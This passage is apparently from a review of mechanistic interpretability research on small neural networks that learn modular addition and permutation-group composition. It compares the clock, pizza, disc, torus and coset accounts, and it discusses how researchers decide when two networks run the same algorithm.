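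Attention makes the clock possible but doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues obtained a network with fully ordinary attention and a width of 1,024 that was a pizza by their criteria. Its distance irrelevance was 0.156 and its gradient symmetricity was 99.5 percent. They also saw a pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, but the pattern gradually disappeared. Because a network uses several circles, they thought some networks might combine both algorithms, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

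These results leave out most of the networks, because Zhong and colleagues first filtered out any whose embedding was not close enough to a set of circles. They measured this closeness, which they called circularity, by taking the four directions along which the embedding vectors vary most, finding how much of the variation along each direction a single cosine wave can account for, and averaging the four results. A network needed a circularity of at least 99.5 percent to pass. Only 34.31 percent of their one-layer transformers passed. For transformers with two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95, 11.55 and 6.08 percent.

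The other networks also got every held-out sum right. Some had embeddings that lay along a line, and others had embeddings that formed three-dimensional loops resembling Lissajous curves, which come from plotting waves of different frequencies against one another. Zhong and colleagues called these algorithms non-circular and left their analysis to future work. When they joined the two input vectors end to end instead of adding them, in a simple network without attention, the embedding was more often non-circular and the distance irrelevance was very high. The logits resembled the clock's pattern but did not match it.

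The experiments deliberately covered the whole range of attention rates and many widths, so the 34.31 percent doesn't estimate how often an ordinary transformer uses circles. The cutoff is also strict, and a network just below it might run a slightly imperfect clock. McCracken and colleagues later attributed the Lissajous-like shapes to components that carry different frequencies, which would make the shapes less unusual than they look. But as of 2024, nobody had worked out an algorithm for these networks. The two named solutions, the clock and the pizza, covered about a third of the one-layer networks in the study that introduced the pizza.

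### How hidden units double an angle

The pair of formulas with absolute values is the simplest way to double an angle, but trained networks use a more complicated one. In one small network, Zhong and colleagues found 44 hidden units working on a single circle. They checked that the weighted sum of the units' outputs closely followed a cosine of twice the midpoint's angle. This confirmed that the units double the angle, but the 44 sets of weights do little to explain why.

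In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a simpler description. They trained transformers with constant attention on addition modulo 59. In the network they studied most closely, nearly all of the 512 hidden units worked mainly with one frequency. Each such unit can be thought of as having a preferred direction θ. The unit is most active when the midpoint lies in that direction and is zero when the midpoint is more than 90 degrees away. Its output weights form a cosine wave over the candidate answers that peaks at the angle 2θ. The units' preferred directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

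For 8 + 6, the midpoint is at 210 degrees. A unit with that preferred direction is fully active, and it raises the logit of 2 the most, because twice 210 degrees is the position of 2. Units that prefer 180 and 240 degrees are 87 percent as active, and their waves peak at 0 and 4. These peaks are equally far from 2 on either side, so the sum of the two waves also peaks at 2. Adding up all the units gives a single wave that peaks at the right answer. Each unit has a fixed direction and a fixed wave that peaks at twice that direction, so the midpoint's angle is doubled only in the sum.

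With more and more units, the sum approaches an integral that has an exact solution. If t is the direction of the midpoint and θ runs over a full turn, then

∫ ReLU[cos(t − θ)] · cos(wc − 2θ) dθ = (2/3) · cos(wc − 2t)

Since 2t equals w(a+b), up to whole turns, the right-hand side is the clock's formula times 2/3. The pizza's extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center, which multiplies the whole sum. A real network has a limited number of units, so it approximates the integral with a sum of rectangles, one for each unit. A rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the unit's preferred direction, and its width depends on the size of the unit's weights. In the example of 8 + 6, twelve evenly spaced units would be enough to come within about 7 percent of the exact integral.

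Yip and colleagues tested this description in two ways. They first calculated the difference between the network's sum and the exact integral for all inputs, which was 3 to 5 percent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. They then used the description to derive an upper limit on the error from the weights alone, without running through every input. The limits were between 48 and 70 percent. Any limit under 100 percent shows that the description captures something real about the weights, but these limits are more than ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute this to their incomplete understanding of the integration. Errors partly cancel where rectangles crowd together next to a gap, and the team had no efficient way to account for this.

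The pattern was common in other networks but not universal. Of 151 networks that differed only in their seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every unit. In 78 of those 100, the output angles were close to twice the input angles for all the main frequencies, and in 54 the directions passed the test for even spread. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, later found the same doubling and even spacing in a simpler ReLU network without attention, trained on addition modulo 23. They describe the sum over units as a majority vote in which the errors of individual units cancel. According to their mathematical analysis, each unit starts with all frequencies present in its random weights, and the one that is initially strongest and best aligned comes to dominate during training. Two seeds can therefore produce networks that use different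 frequencies but work in the same way.

Yip and colleagues' networks had constant attention and should have been pizzas, but the clock formula fitted their complete logits better, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 against 0.86 for the pizza formula. The mismatch can be explained by splitting ReLU(x) into |x|/2 and x/2. The logits from the |x|/2 part fit the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.99. But most units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c), the formula of the accompanying pizza. This term is positive for the right answer when the inputs are nearly opposite, so it gives that answer a lead where the pizza's own lead would vanish. The total then depends much less on a − b and looks like the output of a clock.

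This modifies the earlier view that accompanying pizzas are leftovers from training. Removing them may hardly affect accuracy, since the other circles usually suffice, but they can determine which formula fits the logits. The two teams also used different weight decay settings, 2 for Zhong and colleagues and 0.01 for Yip and colleagues, so the weaker waves may have survived better in the second set of networks. Either way, a test that looks only at the final logits can indicate a clock when most of the hidden layer's computation follows the pizza algorithm. McCracken and colleagues later argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm.

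### Solutions derived on paper

Researchers can also start from the mathematics and write down weights that solve the task. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did this for a network with one hidden layer and no attention, whose units square their input instead of applying ReLU. For inputs a and b, a hidden unit with frequency k computes

( cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂) )²

and its output weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ₃). The angles φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are phases, which shift each wave to the left or right. Squaring a sum produces the product of its two parts, so this network can multiply without attention.

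Expanding the square gives a constant and waves in 2a, 2b, a − b and a + b. Only the wave in a + b is useful. Gromov's solution picks φ₁ and φ₂ at random for each unit and sets φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. The phases then drop out of the term cos w(a+b−c), so the contributions of all units add up at the right answer. Every other term keeps a random phase, so these terms largely cancel over many units. They cancel better as units are added, and a wide enough network gets every sum right. The same weights also work with ReLU, though the network has to be wider.

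Gromov then trained networks of this kind and found periodic weights whose phases came close to obeying the rule. The trained networks did better than the formula at the same width, because training arranged the phases to cancel more fully than random ones would. Yip and colleagues thought this evidence insufficient, because weights of roughly the right form don't establish that a network uses the stated algorithm. But their own networks do obey a version of the rule. These networks use the same embedding for both inputs, so φ₁ and φ₂ are equal, and the rule reduces to the output phase being twice the input phase.

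*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the input weights of ReLU networks trained on modular addition are close to square waves, which jump between two values, but that their main phases still add up as in Gromov's solution. The researchers also trained networks on data with so many wrong labels that they couldn't generalize, then read off the phases and built idealized networks from them. The trained networks had an accuracy of 0.40 percent, and the idealized ones reached 95.8 percent. They conclude that training sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The phases clearly carry useful information, but the idealized network also contains the researchers' knowledge of how to combine them, which the failing network had not learned.

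Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked why training should favor waves. A network's margin is the smallest gap, over all input pairs, between the logit of the right answer and the highest wrong logit. Bigger weights make every gap bigger, so margins should be compared with the total size of the weights held fixed. Morwani and colleagues proved that, for one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring units and a particular measure of total size, every network with the largest possible margin has the same structure. Each unit uses a single frequency, its phases satisfy Gromov's rule, and all (p − 1)/2 frequencies appear in the network.

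An existing theorem links this result to training. It shows that when the penalty on large weights is very small, the weights that best satisfy the training objective have close to the largest possible margin. Training isn't guaranteed to find these weights, but it came close in the experiments. For p = 71, networks of 500 squaring units approached the predicted margin, and almost every unit had a single frequency. ReLU networks with the usual penalty were slightly less pure, with about 90 percent of a typical unit's strength in its main frequency. The result doesn't apply to every architecture. It requires all the frequencies, which would be 56 for p = 113, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five.

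Morwani and colleagues also constructed a network that gets every sum right by working as a lookup table, without using waves. It has two hidden units for each pair of inputs. Let u be 1 if the first input matches the first number in the pair and 0 otherwise, and let v be the same for the second. One unit computes (u + v)² and the other (u − v)². A quarter of the difference between them is uv, which is 1 only if both inputs match, and the output weights send this value to the output for that pair's sum.

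Morwani and colleagues say training does not reach this construction because its margin is smaller than that of the wave solution. It was also too big for the networks they trained, which had 500 units. The construction needs 2p² units, which is 10,082 for p = 71.

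## Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms

McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a more general algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Later that year, several of the same researchers reported that trained networks don't use the clock at all. Under the first claim, both entries stay in the catalog as versions of one algorithm, while under the second, the clock is no longer among the solutions that training produces.

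### Finding a number from its remainders

The Chinese Remainder Theorem concerns recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17, 24 or one of nine others. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 or 88. Only 10 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number below the product of the two divisors, here 7 × 13 = 91, whenever the divisors have no common factor greater than 1.

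This gives a way to add modulo 91. For 50 + 51, the remainders after division by 7 are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. The remainders after division by 13 are 11 and 12, which add up to 23, or 10 modulo 13. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainders of 3 and 10 is 10, which matches 101 − 91 = 10.

A hidden unit can respond to remainders if its frequency divides the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, each number is a sixth of a turn further round the circle than the one before it. The numbers 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60 all land on the same point, so a unit that depends only on this circle responds to them all in the same way. Such a set of numbers is a coset, and there are six here, one for each remainder after division by 6.

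Most of the networks in this literature add modulo a prime, such as 59 or 113, which no frequency above 1 divides. With modulus 67 and frequency 11, six steps cover 66 places, one short of a full turn. The numbers 0, 6 and 12 now land side by side, and a cosine wave that is 1 at 0 is still 0.996 at 6 and 0.98 at 12. McCracken and colleagues call a run of such neighbors an approximate coset. If d is the difference between neighbors on the circle (here 6), an approximate coset around c is the set

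{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

They arrived at this idea after a prediction partly failed. They had expected networks to use the exact theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. Networks did favor frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that don't divide it. Units with either kind of frequency seemed to work the same way.

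### Why a few frequencies are enough

In their model, a hidden unit with frequency f receives

cos w(a − s) + cos w(b − t), with w = 2πf/n

and raises the logit of candidate c by a multiple of cos w(c − s − t). Here n is the modulus, and s and t are the unit's preferred inputs. These weights have the same form as Gromov's, including the rule for the phases. The unit is most active when a is near s and b is near t on its circle, and it then favors answers near s + t, which form an approximate coset. As in Yip and colleagues' networks, units that share a frequency add up to a wave that peaks at the right answer. Waves of several frequencies then single out one number, much as the two remainders single out 10.

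The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. A wrong answer is hard to exclude if it lies close to the right one on every frequency's circle. When the frequencies are random, each extra circle cuts the chance of this by a roughly constant factor, so excluding all n − 1 wrong answers takes a number of circles proportional to log n.

McCracken and colleagues turned this into an approximate formula. Suppose each circle contributes at most 1 to a logit, so that the right answer scores m with m frequencies. Its lead over every wrong answer exceeds δm with probability at least ρ if

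m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = 1/2 and δ ≈ 0.156, the right-hand side is ln n. For n = 91, this is about 4.5, so five random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 15 percent of its score. For n = 113, it is about 4.7, and the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

The number of frequencies in trained networks also closely followed a logarithmic curve, for moduli up to several thousand. But networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding table learn about n/2 frequencies, which is more than they need. The ReLU network that He and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23, for instance, used all 11. McCracken and colleagues found that adding an embedding table or a second hidden layer sharply reduces the number, but they don't know why.

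Some networks add modulo 97 with a single circle, as Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) report in *Beyond Neural Collapse*. McCracken and colleagues had seen such single-frequency solutions only at the edge of the training settings they searched, and noted that these networks score the right answer only slightly above the next best. Tan and colleagues prove that with enough weight decay, one circle is a better solution than spreading the 97 answers evenly over 96 dimensions. They don't compare one circle with several, so the proof doesn't explain why a network would learn one circle rather than several.

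### What the general algorithm includes

In the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem template, a network uses about log n frequencies, units of each frequency respond to different approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network adds up their contributions. The clock and the pizza both fit this template, since both combine several circles and favor the candidate at angle w(a + b). McCracken and colleagues still call the circuits "very different" and claim only that the two share a strategy, as two programs for breadth-first search do.

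Their main evidence is that sine waves describe the hidden units well. When they replaced the sums that units receive with fitted waves, the networks mostly kept their perfect accuracy over a wide range of learning rates and weight decay. For transformers with more than one hidden layer, the fit had to include waves in a + b after the first layer. In a separate set of 5,000 networks trained modulo 66, the frequencies that give exact cosets were more common than others. This supports the comparison with remainders more directly, because the use of sine waves alone doesn't imply that those frequencies would be more common.

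The theorem linking units to approximate cosets adds less than it seems to. Its proof shows that any unit that follows a sine wave satisfies it, so evidence for sine waves is automatically evidence for the template. The template does exclude the lookup table that Morwani and colleagues constructed, whose units respond to individual pairs of inputs, but it can't distinguish between different ways of using several circles.

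McCracken and colleagues place the solution shared by the clock and the pizza at Marr's computational level, but a lookup table can compute addition modulo n without using that solution. The shared solution describes a procedure, so it fits better at the algorithmic level, as a coarser description than the clock or the pizza.

### The disc and the torus

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the networks at a finer level, using the sums that reach the first hidden layer before ReLU acts on them. For each frequency, they took all the units that use it and listed the sum each unit receives for a given pair (a, b). Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Addition modulo 59 has 3,481 pairs, and their points form a shape.

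Suppose each unit receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase φ, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) · cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) · sin φ

The phase is fixed for each unit, so the inputs affect all the units only through the two sums in brackets. Those sums are the coordinates of twice the pizza's midpoint, and the shape is a filled disc. If the two phases vary independently, the units depend on four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which describe two separate angles. The shape is then a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that under some conditions on the phases, the shape is almost certain to be one of these two.

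The clock would give a circle, because the state it passes on depends only on a + b. The theorem rules this out by assuming a wave in a plus a wave in b, which can't produce such a circle. Whether trained networks avoid the clock therefore has to be tested by experiment.

The most direct experiment used the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published as examples of the clock and the pizza. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the sums for one frequency, and the points formed a disc. The units were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues regarded as characteristic of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is theoretically plausible but "does not occur naturally in practice."

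To check this on more networks, they introduced the phase alignment distribution, which measures how often phases match in a given architecture. They trained a network from a random start, picked a hidden unit at random, recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most, and repeated this many times. A unit with equal phases responds most when a = b. They compared transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and two kinds of network without attention, one that adds the input vectors and one that joins them end to end.

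Units in the first three mostly peaked at or near a = b, unlike those in the fourth. On a measure that is zero for identical distributions, constant and ordinary attention were 0.034 apart. Constant attention was 0.199 from the networks with joined inputs, and ordinary attention was 0.172 from them. All these differences were statistically significant, so the two kinds of transformer are very similar in this respect but not identical.

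The paper gives two sample sizes. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, which would be about 176 of each. Two appendices state that the researchers trained 703 of each, or 2,812 in all. The appendices are more explicit, but either number is large enough that a few unusual seeds wouldn't explain the result. A bigger limitation is that the researchers used only one learning rate and one weight decay setting for each architecture, so the sample shows little about how the phases depend on the training settings.

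For networks with up to three hidden layers, the researchers used Betti numbers, which count features of a shape that survive stretching and bending. The first three count separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows.

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With 100 seeds per model, the first hidden layer mostly formed discs in both kinds of transformer and in the networks that add their inputs, but it formed tori in the networks with joined inputs. Later layers formed discs or circles, and the logits formed a shape close to a circle. Some discs in the logits were probably rings with holes too small for the method to detect.

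Betti numbers do not record where each input pair lies, so a circle arranged by a + b has the same Betti numbers as one arranged by a − b. The disc in the first layer is more informative than the circle in the logits, which is weak evidence for a shared method because any network that answers correctly by scoring candidates around a circle must produce something like it.

### From a shared shape to a shared algorithm

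The disc counts strongly against the clock as an account of the published network. On a clock face, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 both equal 2, so if attention had computed the point for a + b, the two pairs would have reached the hidden layer in the same state. On a disc, they arrive on opposite sides of the center, and the hidden layer still has to do the step that the clock assigns to attention.

It is harder to show that two networks with a disc run the same algorithm from start to finish. Both must turn the midpoint into the angle of the answer, but they could do this in different ways, for example with two pairs of absolute values or with many units whose preferred directions are spread around the circle. A researcher can ignore this difference if they count any doubling of the angle as the same step, but not if they want to predict which units matter.

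The networks with ordinary attention also show a trace of the clock algorithm. Some of their first-layer units receive a second wave that depends on a + b, at the same frequency as their main wave. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute this to attention acting as a weak nonlinear layer. So attention does part of the multiplication that Nanda and colleagues described, but too little to replace the disc with a circle.

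Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the older metrics separated the two published networks so clearly because the metrics detect whether the units' two phases match. The researchers recomputed both metrics for their own networks. For gradient symmetricity, they used all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a candidate answer, where Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. Networks that add the input vectors and networks that join them were at opposite extremes on both metrics. Networks with ordinary attention ranged widely between the extremes, depending on how far their phases had drifted apart and how well their frequencies complemented one another.

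Their tables don't support their description of the two kinds of transformer as "very close to each other under all metrics". On the same scale of distance as before, the two kinds are 0.21 apart in distance irrelevance and 0.78 apart in gradient symmetricity, a gap they label a "very strong difference". Neither metric classifies every network correctly, but the two groups really do differ in gradient symmetricity.

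This is compatible with both groups having discs. The disc shows where the 3,481 actual input pairs end up, whereas gradient symmetricity also reflects small changes to the input vectors that no actual input would produce. Attention that depends on the inputs could make the responses to those changes unequal while hardly moving the actual pairs. If so, the two networks handle every actual sum similarly but would respond differently if a researcher altered their embeddings.

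The networks with joined inputs are harder to reconcile with the claim of a single algorithm, because their first layer forms a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that adding the two halves of the torus's coordinates gives the disc, so the disc is a flattened version of the torus. They suggest that all four architectures compute the same map, from the torus of input pairs to the circle of answers, through different intermediate steps.

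However, any correct method that starts and ends with circles carries out that map, including the clock. So if sharing the map makes the torus and the disc one algorithm, the clock is that algorithm too. Excluding the clock because of the shape in its first layer would also separate the torus from the disc. The difference between those two shapes matters in practice, because the pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and this problem doesn't arise on the torus, where every pair is equally far from the center.

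### Standards for counting algorithms

The dispute is partly about when two algorithms count as the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a general rule that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They also offer a way to test whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is.

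The researchers first alter parts of the first network that don't affect its behavior, which gives a variant that should have the same interpretation. They then compare the variant with each of the two networks by measuring how well a linear formula can convert the variant's internal states into the network's, and the reverse. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant should be closer to its own original only about half the time. The researchers repeat this with many variants of both networks and convert the results into a score called congruity, which is 1 if the variants are closer to their own originals half the time and 0 if they always are.

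Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with known solutions, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it and made 100 transformers from each. Four begin by sorting the list, and the other two look for repeated numbers without sorting. Networks made from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks made from different sorting programs, and 0.01 between those made from sorting programs and those made from the other two. The score of 0.43 doesn't determine whether to describe the programs as six algorithms or as two families.

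They also prove that anyone who counts algorithms must first choose a level of detail. Suppose two networks count as equivalent whenever they match at some level of description. One can describe any network as a single box that turns inputs into outputs, and at that level all networks with the same outputs match. "Same algorithm" then means only "same function".

Sun and Toneva did not apply their test to modular addition, and applying it directly would probably give a much longer list. A linear formula can't turn waves of one frequency into waves of another when the comparison covers all input pairs, so two pizzas with different frequencies would look unrelated. McCracken and colleagues deal with this by relabeling the inputs. With a prime modulus, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other. One relabeling can align two circles, but it usually can't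 align two whole sets of them.

The number of different algorithms depends on the standard used to tell them apart, as four solutions show: the clock, the pizza's disc, the torus and the lookup table that Morwani and colleagues built.

| Standard for "the same algorithm" | Solutions that merge | Entries on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | All four | 1 |
| Same general strategy, as in McCracken and colleagues' template | Clock, disc and torus | 2 |
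| Same kind of state entering the first hidden layer | None | 4 |
| States that a linear formula can convert into one another, without relabeling | None, and different sets of frequencies also count separately | More than 4 |

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found only the disc and the torus in trained networks, so by the third standard two of the four entries describe what training produced in their experiments.

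Other researchers use different standards and don't always discuss the choice. In its review of earlier work, *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, cites the clock and the pizza as proof that one task can have several algorithms, but also credits the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem with unifying all known algorithms for addition. Both statements can be true, but only at different levels of detail.

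*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) explicitly counts two networks as running the same algorithm if they share the Fourier-based computation, regardless of which units carry it out. For addition modulo 31, standard training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of 154 out of 256 hidden units, while a modified training rule spread it over 254. Sager and colleagues count this as one algorithm in two circuits. But the spread-out network tolerates the deletion of units better, and the concentrated one learns subtraction about twice as fast afterwards.

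They also report that none of their networks used the pizza, so they still treat it as a separate alternative. Their networks receive the two inputs joined end to end, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus with that same arrangement. The result therefore agrees with the work on shapes and doesn't show that the networks use the clock.

### Merged and withdrawn entries

Merging two catalog entries gives a broader entry that is more likely to be true of an unexamined network but predicts less about it. For example, "it combines several circles" is more likely to be true than "it uses the midpoint", but it doesn't predict whether each circle will be unreliable for numbers on opposite sides, which is true of the disc and false of the torus. A catalog can preserve this information by keeping the narrower entries under the broader one and stating what distinguishes them.

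The disc in the published network rules out the clock as an explanation of that network. The clock's equations are still correct, so it remains a way a network could add, but it is now a less likely candidate for an unexamined network with ordinary attention. The experiments on shapes all used addition modulo 59, so they don't directly show how the network that Nanda and colleagues trained modulo 113 combines its angles. The evidence for that network's five circles and final formula holds however it combines them.

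Revising a catalog can also extend what it covers. The work that cast doubt on the clock added the torus to the catalog, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say nobody had identified it before. McCracken and colleagues' explanation of the Lissajous-like embeddings could extend the coverage further. In one of their networks, with frequencies 8, 25, 35 and 42, plotting two main directions of the embedding against each other gave a circle if both had the same frequency and a Lissajous curve if they had different ones. If this explanation holds generally, many of the networks that failed the test for circular embeddings use ordinary circles, and the existing entries may apply to far more than a third of the one-layer transformers in that study.

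## Group composition: three accounts of the same networks

Researchers first described the clock and the pizza as the methods of two different networks, but they disagreed about how the same kind of network composes elements of S₅, the group of reorderings of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that these networks multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues rebuilt the setup and concluded that the networks sort reorderings into blocks. Wu and colleagues then found structure that both teams had missed and that explains much of what each team saw.

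### Matrices and blocks for three objects

Three objects have six possible orders: 123, 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. Each order stands for the reordering that produces it from 123. If the objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each reordering moves the triangle so that it looks the same afterward: doing nothing, a third of a turn in either direction, or a flip over one of three axes. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses this group to illustrate the mathematics. Each movement has its own 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for one movement followed by the other.

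Matrices that match a group in this way form a representation of it. The triangle gives an irreducible representation (irrep) because no line through the center stays in place under all six movements. By contrast, the 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle three coordinates leave their sum unchanged, so they split into a one-dimensional part that every shuffle leaves unchanged and the triangle's two-dimensional representation. The group has two more irreps, whose matrices are single numbers. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every reordering. The sign irrep assigns 1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

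The blocks come from subgroups. The reorderings 123 and 213 form a subgroup because they, and any combination of them, leave object 3 in third place. Sorting all six reorderings by the place of object 3 gives three blocks of equal size, the cosets of this subgroup: {123, 213}, {132, 231} and {312, 321}. Sorting them by which object is in third place gives different blocks: {123, 213}, {132, 312} and {231, 321}. Mathematicians distinguish the two kinds as left and right cosets.

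Both kinds are useful for composition. If the first reordering puts object 3 in second place, and the second moves whatever is in second place to first, the result has object 3 in first place. The block of each input is enough to work out this part of the answer.

### Multiplying matrices

Let xy stand for the correct answer, the reordering x followed by y, and let ρ be an irrep. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed has three steps:

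1. Look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(xy).
3. Score each candidate z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes z. The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

If z is the right answer, the product in step 3 is the identity matrix, which has the highest trace. For the triangle, the right answer scores 2, the three candidates that differ from it by a flip score 0, and the two that differ by a rotation score −1. For modular addition, ρ(x) is a rotation matrix and the trace is 2 cos w(x+y−z), twice the clock's formula. The algorithm therefore extends the clock to every finite group.

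S₅ has seven irreps, whose matrices have 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 rows. The standard irrep has four-row matrices and comes from shuffling five coordinates, just as the triangle comes from shuffling three. Multiplying each of its matrices by the sign of its permutation gives the other four-row irrep, the sign-standard.

In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, 119 of the 128 hidden units used only the standard irrep, seven used only the sign irrep, and two were never active. The traces of these two irreps explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits. When the researchers deleted the part of the hidden layer's output that followed ρ(xy) for the standard irrep, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that would result from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Deleting the parts that followed only ρ(x) or only ρ(y) made no difference.

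These results support the lookup and the final scores better than they support the multiplication. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 products of single numbers, and Chughtai and colleagues explained how ReLU units could do the multiplication only for one-dimensional irreps. Finding ρ(xy) in the hidden layer doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices either. The last step is a weighted sum, so any network whose logits follow these traces must have the entries of ρ(xy) in its hidden layer, however it computed them.

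### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues used their account to test the universality hypothesis, which they split into a strong and a weak form. Strong universality is the claim that networks trained in similar ways end up with the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that they share general principles but differ in the components they use.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination, and concluded that every network followed the matrix algorithm. But the choice of irreps varied. Across the 50 seeds they ran on S₅, the networks learned the sign and standard irreps most often and never learned the six-row irrep. Most networks used two irreps, but some used more. Transformers had more weights than the networks without attention but consistently used fewer irreps. The researchers took these results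 as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

They also suggested that real tasks might have a "periodic table" of features from which networks draw. For a finite group, mathematicians know every irrep, so they can write out the whole table before anyone trains a network. This makes the catalog for group composition unusual, because the list of components is complete but researchers disagree about how networks combine them. The verdict on weak universality depends on that dispute, because if hidden units do something other than multiply matrices, the principle the networks share must be a different one.

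### Sorting into cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the reorderings of six objects. When they plotted the contribution of one input to a single hidden unit, they saw only a few distinct values, each corresponding to one coset of a subgroup. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S₅, and all 1,455 of S₆, for the one whose cosets best fitted each unit. To measure the fit, they added up the variance within each coset and divided the sum by the unit's total variance. More than 99.2 percent of the units scored below 1, and most of those scored below one in a million.

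One of their examples is a unit that helps determine whether object 1 ends up in fifth place. It receives one number from each input:

| Place p | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first reordering puts object 1 in place p | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| The second reordering moves the object in place p to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers add up to zero exactly when both refer to the same place, meaning object 1 ends up in fifth place. Of the other twenty combinations, ten give a positive sum and ten a negative one. ReLU also turns the negative sums into zero, so this unit is inactive in half of the cases where object 1 ends up elsewhere. A companion unit with all signs reversed is active in those cases. When either unit is active, its output weights raise the scores of candidates that put object 1 somewhere other than fifth place. The 25 such pairs of object and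 place together identify the reordering.

To test whether these units account for the networks' accuracy, Stander and colleagues deleted every unit that scored 1 or more on their measure. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks and fell to 99 and 98 percent in the other two.

Stander and colleagues also offered an explanation for the traces that Chughtai and colleagues had found in the logits. For the standard irrep, a candidate's trace is the number of objects it puts in the same place as the right answer, minus 1. With three objects, this gives 3 − 1 = 2 for the right answer, 1 − 1 = 0 for a flip and 0 − 1 = −1 for a rotation, the same numbers as before. A network that counts shared placements can therefore produce the same logits as one that multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix lookup tables or matrix multiplication in the weights, except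 for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers.

### Interventions that a different network also passes

Stander and colleagues then altered their S₅ networks to test the coset account's predictions. Swapping the two embedding tables should ruin the network, because one stores left cosets and the other right cosets. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the hidden units should do no harm, but reversing only one should stop the numbers from canceling. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, since a single unit would then respond to negative sums too. Noise that pushes the units upward should do more damage than noise that pushes them downward, because the method relies on many sums staying near zero.

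All of these predictions came true. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and the one that contains only 0, so its networks cannot use the coset algorithm. (The approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues don't come from subgroups.)

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy modulo 53 |
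|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embedding tables | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

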